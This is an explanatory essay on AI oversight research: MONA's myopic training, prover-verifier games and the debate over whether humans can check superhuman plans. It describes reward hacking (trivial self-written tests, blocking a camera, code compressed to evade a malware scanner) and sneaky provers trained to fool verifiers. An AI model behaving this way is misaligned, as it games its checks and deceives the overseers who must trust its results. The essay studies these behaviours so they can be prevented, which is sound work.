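An operator who does not trust any translation of an unfamiliar plan could use only plans they can follow. It would be better to train the AI so that it has no reason to develop unfamiliar plans than just to refuse them. Refusal alone would leave the AI's training unchanged, and an AI rewarded for plans that pass inspection and then get good results may learn to describe unfamiliar plans in familiar terms.

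Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", as a way to allow only plans that overseers can follow. They compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo's Move 37 lay outside that area, where people can only guess whether an AI's actions are good. Much research on overseeing AI tries to widen the beam, for instance by giving people AI assistants, while MONA tries to keep the AI within the existing beam.

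### Where an agent's foresight comes from

MONA changes reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Suppose the agent is in state s_i and takes an action a_i, which earns a reward r(s_i, a_i). Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ]

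The sum runs over every later step j, from i + 1 to the final step T. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less, and E is an average over the ways events might go. Because later rewards count, training strengthens any early action that leads to them, whether or not anyone understands why it does. An agent can therefore learn a brilliant move whose purpose becomes clear only a hundred moves later.

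The same process can teach an agent to "reward hack", or earn a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two actions that would not earn the reward separately. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. Flattering a user to get a good rating is a single-step hack.

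An agent trained with MONA instead maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The formula includes no later rewards, so the optimisation is short-sighted, or "myopic". The foresight has to come from the overseer, who forecasts without seeing how things turned out. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, call this "foresight-via-reward", as opposed to the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary training.

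The agent does not have to copy people. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that it could work at a speed and scale people can't match, or devise a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work. But training does not reward a strategy whose merits the overseer cannot see. A tenth-century overseer judging ways to cool a house would expect good results from leading a stream through the living room and none from compressing a vapour, as an air conditioner does. Training would therefore steer the agent towards the stream, even though the air conditioner would make the house much cooler.

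Companies already train chatbots in a somewhat similar way. People usually rate one reply at a time, and training raises those ratings without regard to what follows. *MONA three month later* makes this comparison and adds that MONA can also let the agent pursue rewards from its environment over a limited number of steps.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes what each kind of agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a "control incentive" on something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the present state and reward and on every later state and reward until the task ends. A MONA agent has one only on the present state and the two parts of the present reward, one of which is the overseer's approval. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which a control incentive exists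 exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward the agent is maximising. For a MONA agent, no such chain passes through later states or rewards, but the agent still has a reason to impress the overseer.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model, which they did not train, scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. They trained the model on 649 problems, evaluated it on another 500, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so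 they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

Perfect tests earned about 0.1 and perfect code about 1, before the length penalty. Suppose the agent writes ten varied tests and its code passes six, for a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If it writes the same trivial test ten times and its code passes all ten, the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training compares the totals and favours the trivial tests. MONA compares only the scores for writing the tests, which are 0.1 in both cases, so it gives the agent no reason to make them trivial.

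The agents behaved much as expected. On a list-sorting problem, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote ten identical tests using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across the problems, the ordinary agent scored higher on the training reward but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both agents had the same rewards and tried hacks during training, so the difference came from whether success in the second step counted towards the first.

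MONA worked without anyone having to notice the trivial tests, and this is its main attraction for an overseer who cannot follow everything. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner might catch the malicious code, but ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of this trick.

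The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera would detect it and end the episode. But if the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both into the hole. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, with a limit of 50 steps. The second box offset the penalty for 100 steps, so the hack increased the total reward whenever there was time to complete it.

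To simulate approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent that always behaved as intended would do from each position, then added varying amounts of random error. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned to push in a single box. At longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the approval was very noisy, the agent often failed at the task with a short horizon and needed a longer one to do well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Outside a gridworld, nobody would know in advance which horizons were safe, because that depends on how many steps the hack takes.

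An agent might avoid a hack only because it never comes across it. To test this, the team started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. So MONA can remove an existing hack as well as keep an agent from finding one.

People can easily understand all of these hacks, since the researchers designed the tasks to make cheating visible. The experiments show that MONA can work when the overseer fails to notice a hack, but they do not directly test strategies built on concepts that people lack. The same reasoning should apply to those strategies, because an agent that gets nothing from later rewards has no more reason to learn a hack that people can't understand than a simple one, but this is an inference from the theorem.

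### Who makes the forecast

An overseer can be more or less strict about approval. The strictest rule is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task in their own way. Under a looser rule, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, the overseer approves an action if they can see why it would be useful with the agent carrying on from there. To allow still more, the overseer could ask a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen, or run the plan in a simulator. The loosest option is to wait for the real result and reward that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

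Relaxing the requirement that overseers can follow a plan lets in more good strategies that they do not understand, but also more hacks. In an experiment on loan applications, MONA prevented a hack that ordinary training produced, but hacking returned when approval depended on how a frozen copy of the model completed the task.

The team has become more cautious about prediction markets. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah listed them as an acceptable source of approval, but the follow-up warns overseers against rating the outcome that a very accurate forecaster predicts. Traders who have spotted how a plan cheats might correctly predict that it will score well. The overseer would see only the high prediction and reward the cheating.

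This warning conflicts with the most promising remedy for a bad translation, which is to ask an AI for a long-range forecast in familiar terms. That works for comparing two finished plans, such as the ones for the farming region. But if the overseer based approval on such forecasts during training, the agent would learn to do whatever made them look good, for reasons the overseer might not understand. An overseer who wants MONA's protection therefore cannot use such forecasts in training, though an operator could still ask for one before approving the finished plan.

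### What still gets through

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem, although the length penalty made this a poor strategy. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to spot and do less damage, if designers keep each step small enough to judge. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable AI, which could give a complete design for a new organism in one step, as a single message.

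The overseer can also make mistakes. Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to make each step look as good as possible. If it can explain its choices, it could teach the overseer something true or talk them into approving a bad step. Even if the agent misleads no one, the overseer could approve a bad step because they are missing a fact. An overseer in 1930 would have approved CFCs as a safe refrigerant. They understood why the gas was useful, so they would have thought they could follow the plan, but no one yet knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

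Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee of safety, even if the optimisation is perfect. A series of steps that each look best to people might happen to lead to a disaster, as with the city's traffic lights. MONA only ensures that training does not reward the agent for causing the disaster. An agent also might not want what its training rewarded. It might have goals of its own and choose an action now that commits its later selves to them.

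Some readers of the first post doubted that the method would be very useful. One asked whether an agent that operates a computer would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. The team replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of a click on "Menu", but would then approve of going back and clicking on "Book", so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The team also recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, which should prevent many such mistakes. Another question was why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. The team answered that MONA usually lowers the measured reward, and that there was little serious reward hacking in early 2025 for it to prevent.

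### The strategies it gives up

The larger drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that a MONA agent will not learn very good strategies that people cannot understand, just as it will not learn harmful ones they cannot understand. They think Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. In Go, giving up such moves would have had no benefit, since the rules already define winning exactly. The team recommends MONA when people trust neither their measure of success nor their ability to judge the agent's steps. They proposed it for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025.

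An imperfect overseer might make this drawback worse. Heath (2026) returned to the grid with the camera in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the DeepMind team's earlier results, an ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes and did what the designers intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time, but its approval came from an overseer with a perfect idea of good behaviour. Heath replaced this overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack.

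The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of episodes. Its average score was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 it would have got by wandering around for 50 steps. As Heath acknowledges, an agent this bad at pushing boxes has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about MONA. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have become competent or started hacking. Heath's comparison of ordinary training with MONA also used the released results rather than new full-length runs, so it is more a check of the original data than an independent replication.

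### If humans worked for ants

The grid cannot show how much people would lose by restricting a far more capable AI to what they understand. Nobody can list the good strategies that people could never think of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem by putting humans in the AI's place. He imagines seven memoirs by humans who serve ants, each under a different arrangement, and asks which arrangement the ants should want.

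Conitzer assumes that the ants can make whichever arrangement they choose work, and he sets aside whether the humans would really obey or ought to be free. In his setup, the humans have to do what the ants want in terms of the ants' own concepts, not simply what humans think is good for ants. He also assumes that nobody may enhance the ants' minds and that the ants cannot understand infection, however well the humans explain it. He does not claim to cover every possible arrangement.

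In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study the world, so they do not know what to do when disease strikes. In the second, they have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. The remaining arrangements can be read as attempts to get the benefits of human knowledge without outcomes like the farms.

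Letting the humans study in their spare time does not help if they still do only the old tasks. They identify a deadly fungus, but the colonies collapse anyway. Some researchers propose letting AI give information but not act. Under this rule, the humans can tell the ants where food is, and sometimes where predators are, but they cannot warn them about the fungus because the ants cannot understand the warning.

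The fifth memoir comes closest to allowing only plans that overseers can follow. The humans may act on anything they have learned, but only in ways the ants recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony and keep others from going near it. They cannot make or use an antifungal, because this is too far from anything an ant could understand. Eventually the fungus spreads and many colonies collapse.

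MONA would be stricter than this in requiring overseers to see why a step helps before they approve it. The ants in the fifth memoir recognise the action without understanding the reason for it, and ants with no idea of infection would see no point in leading a nestmate away. But recognising an action is weak protection. A tenth-century builder would recognise bending a pipe and lighting a fire, and these could be parts of almost any machine. Conitzer notes that humans limited to familiar actions might lead ants towards anteaters in order to kill the anteaters at the last moment.

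The sixth arrangement protects certain concepts instead of limiting actions. The humans must not alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred, but may do anything else to keep the ants safe. The humans eventually have laboratories across Mars and plans to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants do very well by their present standards, but they can never live on another planet, even if they would have liked to, because that would require a slightly different ant hill. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could separate what may change from what may not, and a protected concept might refer to nothing real, as "ghost" would for people who care what happens to ghosts.

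In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much disagreement, it decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer questions whether there is any fact about what the ants would want. An ant that could understand relativity would be so different from real ants that we might learn little from its wishes about what they want. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

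Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. He concludes that many current approaches are inadequate for aligning an AI that is to us roughly what we are to ants, though they may be valuable for less extreme systems. He does not think the problem is hopeless. People might settle for one of these arrangements and give up some of what the universe has to offer, but he thinks they should then admit what they are giving up.

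Much depends on whether the comparison with ants is fair. Conitzer considers that AI may not get so far ahead, and that people could still understand its reasons with enough time and help. He doubts this, partly because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. But physicists use the theory to predict what their devices will do, and an operator needs predictions more than intuitions. For concepts that people can learn, the restriction need not be permanent. The tenth-century builder could refuse the air conditioner, take lessons, and approve it a few years later. The Council's question would also make more sense, since the builder would be much the same person after the lessons and could simply be asked.

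A delay of a few years is acceptable only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. For example, the ants in the fifth memoir could have lived happily without antifungals if there had been no fungus.

### Whether a plan people can check could be powerful enough

Yudkowsky believes humanity does face such a threat, from AI itself. In his 2022 list of fatal problems, in a later version published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he claims that no plan people can check would be powerful enough to save them.

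He begins with the danger that one developer's caution won't make the others careful. Once one group has an AI that could destroy the world, he expects several others to have one within a couple of years. The first group would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required.

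If people already knew how to do something so drastic, they would not need to wait for AI. The plan must therefore depend on something the AI has worked out and people have not, even if it is only that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky infers that people could not use their own knowledge to work out all the plan's effects. An AI whose actions people could fully foresee would be weaker than them in that area. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", where AGI means AI with general abilities at least equal to ours.

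If he is right, MONA gives up exactly the strategies that people would need. Yudkowsky compares AI that is safe because it is weak to a sponge, which is also very safe but does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

People may still be able to check a plan they could not have thought of. They can often understand a fact they did not discover, such as that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and they approve ordinary plans without foreseeing all the effects. Yudkowsky answers that ordinary plans don't usually come from a powerful mind that may be trying to deceive us, and that nobody could be sure of seeing through even a human of equal intelligence who wanted to fool them. This supports suspicion of plans from an untrustworthy AI. It is a weaker argument against plans from an AI that isn't trying to deceive us, when the only difficulty is that people lack some of the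 concepts.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it conflicts with experience in research and development, where, in virtually every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act. AI systems that people can trust could lower the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unsafe AI might have used to grow. Many modest contributions that people can check might then achieve as much as a single uncheckable plan.

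Christiano also expects the gap in concepts to be smaller than Yudkowsky does. AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting people, and may build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit research that resembles human science. He expects early systems to carry out big technical projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks that gave quicker feedback. Work done this way would leave intermediate results for people to inspect.

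Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on much else. He thinks that AI will eventually be "wildly superhuman", that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if such systems were unaligned, and that people may not get a second try. He also says that his main hopes for alignment do not depend on people being able to check an AI's plans. His reply mostly lists positions without arguing for them, so his remark about research and development summarizes experience rather than making a case.

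Wentworth, who doubts that AI's concepts will be very alien, disagrees with Christiano here. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that they differ mainly over how easy it is to check solutions. He suspects Christiano believes that verification is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that verification is easier than generation. For example, if an AI did the equivalent of ten thousand years of human work to find a plan, and people needed ten years to check it, checking would be a thousand times easier than finding the plan but still far too slow for an operator who has to decide this afternoon.

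In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are poor at finding bugs in computer code but can fairly easily confirm one if a language model points to the line and gives an input that makes it fail. This is a strong case for giving operators AI critics. But an operator who approves a plan needs something closer to confirmation that it has no flaws, which is much harder to get than confirmation of a single flaw. An AI critic can help with this only if it finds the serious flaws and describes them in terms the operator understands.

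Producing a good solution is sometimes easier than checking one. A programmer can write a program that is sure to stop by using only simple constructions that always do, but may be unable to tell whether somebody else's tangled program ever stops. This is a reason to restrict how an AI makes its plans, as MONA does, instead of letting it produce any plan and trying to sort the good from the bad afterwards.

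Christiano's experience comes mostly from cases where the checker and the inventor share a field. An engineer who reviews a colleague's design, for example, already has nearly all the concepts in it. A checker who lacks the concepts has to spend time learning them, but learning is usually much quicker than discovery. It took people centuries to work out how pressure, heat and electricity behave, and a student can now learn enough in a few months to understand an air conditioner. So checking a plan is probably still easier than finding one when people can learn the concepts involved. This supports Christiano's claim, though not the stronger one that Wentworth attributes to him. Experience in research and development is no guide to plans that depend on concepts people could never learn.

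One commenter on Wentworth's post was amused that so many clever people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers, and suggested that the disagreement might itself be a sign that verification is hard. Another reply said the question is very testable but laborious to test, since it would take deep investigations of many cases.

How much people would lose by using MONA depends largely on whether overseers can recognise good steps that they couldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects an expert's accurate estimate of how well they themselves would do after each action, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If approval instead reflects how well the best possible player would do, the agent is as good as that player. Real overseers would fall between the two. If they can recognise good steps well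 beyond those they could have thought of, a MONA agent could far surpass them while still taking only steps they can follow. If they can't, it may be only a little better than they are, and a developer who accepted that limit would have to worry about competitors who didn't.

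## Training AI to give answers that a weaker checker can verify

MONA limits which solutions an AI learns to find. Another approach rewards any correct solution, but also trains the AI to write it up so that a weaker system can check it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treated this as a game between a strong prover model, which argues for an answer, and a weaker verifier model, which decides whether to accept it. They tested the game on simple yes-or-no tasks. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics at OpenAI, using language models from the GPT-4 family.

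In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a prover only to get the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as this training went on, making nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one.

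### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In the game, one model is instructed to play either a helpful prover or a sneaky one. Both roles earn a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute in the main experiment.

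Each round starts by training a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. Any trick that works becomes an example for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. Two rounds later, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75 instead of 45.

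Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it. Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if z ends with the right answer and 0 if it does not. Then the conditions are:

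Completeness: for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every x and every prover π, if correct(x, π(x)) = 0, then v(x, π(x)) = 0

The word "correct" here refers only to the final answer. A solution that reaches 45 by two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. Roughly, if the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would do better by using it, and the verifier would then lose points. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution. A real network can't, and training may not find the equilibrium, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack each verifier. These attacks generally took longer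 to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

If the two provers write in different styles, a verifier can also do well by learning to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance in the last round.

The size gap between the models also matters. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense, such as one solution that repeated a promise to define "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say poor training settings might explain both failures, but they suspect a verifier can be too weak for checking to be possible. This is a worry for operators,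 who may be further behind a future AI than the smallest verifier was behind its prover.

### The legibility tax

To test whether the training helped people, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, again with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, which were easy to check but more often wrong. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model carried over to people.

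The contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. This comes from a pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the training made honest solutions easier for people to check and dishonest ones harder to catch, so whether it helps an operator depends on which kind the AI writes.

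The checkable model got about 60 percent of the problems right, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The idea of a tax comes from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. For example, if a model can match another only by attempting every problem twice and keeping the better attempt, the tax is 100 percent. Leike thinks even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market, but a tax many times larger could be acceptable for AI that does safety research. An operator with one important plan to approve might accept using twice the computing, but nobody has shown that this would recover the lost 20 points.

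### Leaving the solver alone

One explanation for the tax is that the prover has to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier uses to check it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested training a second model to turn the first one's rough working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

The solver is trained only for correctness and then left unchanged. A faithful translator reads the problem and the solver's solution, then writes a clearer solution with the same final answer. A sneaky translator tries to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and is given the right answer to make sure its own differs. The verifier is given the problem and a translation, but not the solver's original solution.

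A translator loses 2 points if its final answer doesn't fit its role. It also loses 2 points if the verifier finds its solution less convincing than the average of its four attempts at the problem. Otherwise, its reward is the number of standard deviations by which it beats that average. For the faithful translator, this reward becomes a penalty when the solver was wrong, which is meant to discourage it from arguing well for a wrong answer. But one score out of four is always less than 2 standard deviations above the average, so this penalty is smaller than the 2 points for being unconvincing. Training therefore still favours a fairly convincing defence of the wrong answer over a weak one.

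Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution. They also prove the converse. The theorem doesn't make the solver more accurate. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to defend the wrong answer, and only a good enough verifier will reject it.

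On 1,024 test problems, the base model got 9.6 percent right. Training raised the solver to 57.0 percent, and the translator got 56.9 percent. The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8 percent of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary single-prover game reached 22.3 percent.

The high match rate is not very surprising, since the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The 22.3 percent figure is also a poor estimate of the legibility tax, because Kim and Lee changed several details of the OpenAI method and stopped after four rounds. They say the prover may have done badly partly because it had no space for reasoning before writing its proof. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2, from 2023, and the verifier was a small Qwen2 model from 2024. The translations became shorter and more structured, but translation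 removes the tax only if people or weaker models can really check the results, and nobody has measured whether people can.

### Keeping the answer and keeping the reasoning

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They also instruct the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether it does.

In one of the paper's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The trained solver calculates 126 for today, adds 42, and gets 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator writes down 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator from the same round writes much the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The faithful translation is perfect by the paper's measure, but it leaves out the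 only step that would distinguish it from the sneaky one.

A translator could also replace the whole argument with a different one. Suppose a shop has 8 shelves with 12 jars on each, and the solver finds the total from remainders rather than by multiplying 8 by 12. Dividing 12 by 9 leaves 3, and 8 times 3 is 24, which leaves 6 when divided by 9. Dividing 12 by 11 leaves 1, and 8 times 1 is 8. The total must therefore leave 6 when divided by 9 and 8 when divided by 11, and 96 is the only number below 99 that does. The translator writes that 8 shelves of 10 jars make 80, the other 2 jars on each shelf make 16, and the total is 96. Both texts end in 96, so the translation scores as perfectly faithful, although it shares no step with the original.

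This does no harm to someone who wants to know how many jars there are, because the textbook argument proves the answer even if the solver guessed. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the solver will do on other problems. With 10 shelves, the right answer is 120. A solver that always picked the number below 99 would answer 21, and a reader couldn't tell that from the translation.

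AI systems sometimes reach the same result as people by a different route. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' proofs of all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* with those in a standard English edition. Claude Opus 4.6 took a genuinely different path about 27 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra about 35 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 about 7 percent. The models tended to build arguments from definitions and postulates where the human proofs cite later theorems. The few proofs with errors came from Opus, which redid them until they were valid. All these routes use Euclid's concepts, so a patient reader could follow them, and the choice of route doesn't affect whether a theorem is true.

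A plan is different because its side effects depend on how it reaches its goal. Suppose an AI works out that putting tiny machines in the farming region's soil will produce 40,000 tonnes of wheat. A translator might describe this as a plan to produce 40,000 tonnes through better seed and drainage. The translation is faithful in Kim and Lee's sense because the number is the same. An operator could check every line of it and find nothing wrong, even though the actual plan would still put machines in the soil.

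The operator could carry out the translated plan instead of the original. That would be safer, because the operator would have read the plan that people follow. But seed and drainage alone might not produce 40,000 tonnes. If the large harvest depended on the machines, the region would grow less wheat, and that loss would be the legibility tax.

A stricter reward could compare the steps behind the two answers as well as the answers themselves. For instance, another model could try to rebuild the solver's steps from the translation, much as a reconstructor rebuilds an activation from text, though a good score would have similar weaknesses. The verifier in Kim and Lee's game can't compare the steps because it isn't given the solver's work.

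Reading the solver's work may not show how it reached its answer either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning that two models had written for grade-school mathematics problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to say which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. An earlier sentence counted as an influence if the model would have written something different without it. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test was rather hard, since a filler sentence such as "let me break this down step by step" can change what the model writes next without affecting the mathematics. Still, participants had little idea which sentences the model depended on, even though they could follow the arithmetic.

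Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measure the two properties separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). Reasoning is sufficient if another model can get the answer from it without seeing the question, and it is causally important if cutting it short changes the answer. When they trained a small model for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle, sufficiency fell on 17 and causal importance on 19. Adding a reward for either property generally improved both without reducing accuracy, so making reasoning more legible need not make answers less accurate. However, their checker was a stronger model than the one that wrote the reasoning, whereas an operator would be the weaker party. A separate translator would do badly on causal importance however clearly it wrote, because the solver chooses the answer before the translator starts.

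### Harder problems and human readers

Grade-school mathematics is an easy test of legibility, since everyone who checks the solutions already has the concepts. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. It collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and gave partial copies to two much weaker models, to see how much of the reasoning they needed to answer correctly. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weak models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can be both capable and helpful to a weaker reader. Helpful reasoning was also easier for weak models to check in mathematics and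 logic, though less clearly so in science, where more depends on knowing the facts.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found a similar conflict in a study with human readers, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small models on several versions of the same reasoning, and three of the models were most accurate when trained on the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1. A hundred people rated the versions for clarity, giving the raw reasoning about 3.4 out of 5, a summary by another model about 4.5, and an explanation written afterwards about 4.3. This is encouraging for translators, but the participants rated how well they understood the reasoning, and the study did not test whether they could catch a mistake in it.

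*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes a test in which experts judged AI solutions to much harder problems. In the second batch of the First Proof project, specialists refereed four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. Seven of the problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. So AI can already write some research-level proofs that people in the field can check.

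Tao also warns that training can improve exposition too much. When mathematicians write a proof, the parts they found difficult usually show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A proof can be "too slickly written", so that its hard steps look as easy as its routine ones. A reward for convincing a verifier could well teach a translator to write this way. For an operator who lacks one of the concepts in a plan, a clumsy passage might be the only sign of where the trouble is.

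### Plans without an answer key

Training a verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct. Kim and Lee's verifier and sneaky translator both need an answer key, though their test for faithfulness does not, since it only compares the translator with the solver. Plans have no answer key, at least until people have carried them out. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on many kinds of problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

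Old plans with known results could supply some labels, but the labels would be only as good as people's knowledge of the side effects. In 1930, people labeling honestly would have marked CFCs as a safe refrigerant. Training on that label would have taught a verifier to accept CFCs and a prover to argue clearly that they were safe.

A verifier's error rate with one AI may also be a poor guide to its error rate with the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass the same check more often, and advises measuring the error rate again whenever the model changes. Adding more AI judges can make matters worse if they miss the same errors.

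Some recent work tries to make better use of the experts available. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tests and trains AI on problems too broad for any one expert. It relies on experts to reject wrong options, which they can often do even when they may not know the right answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has one step propose errors in a solution and another decide whether they are real, so that experts review only the solutions that survive. Experts confirmed some of its findings on open mathematical conjectures, which have no answer key. For a plan, a soil scientist and an engineer might each rule out dangers that the other would miss. But if neither had a concept of the machines, their lack of objections would be much weaker evidence that the plan was safe.

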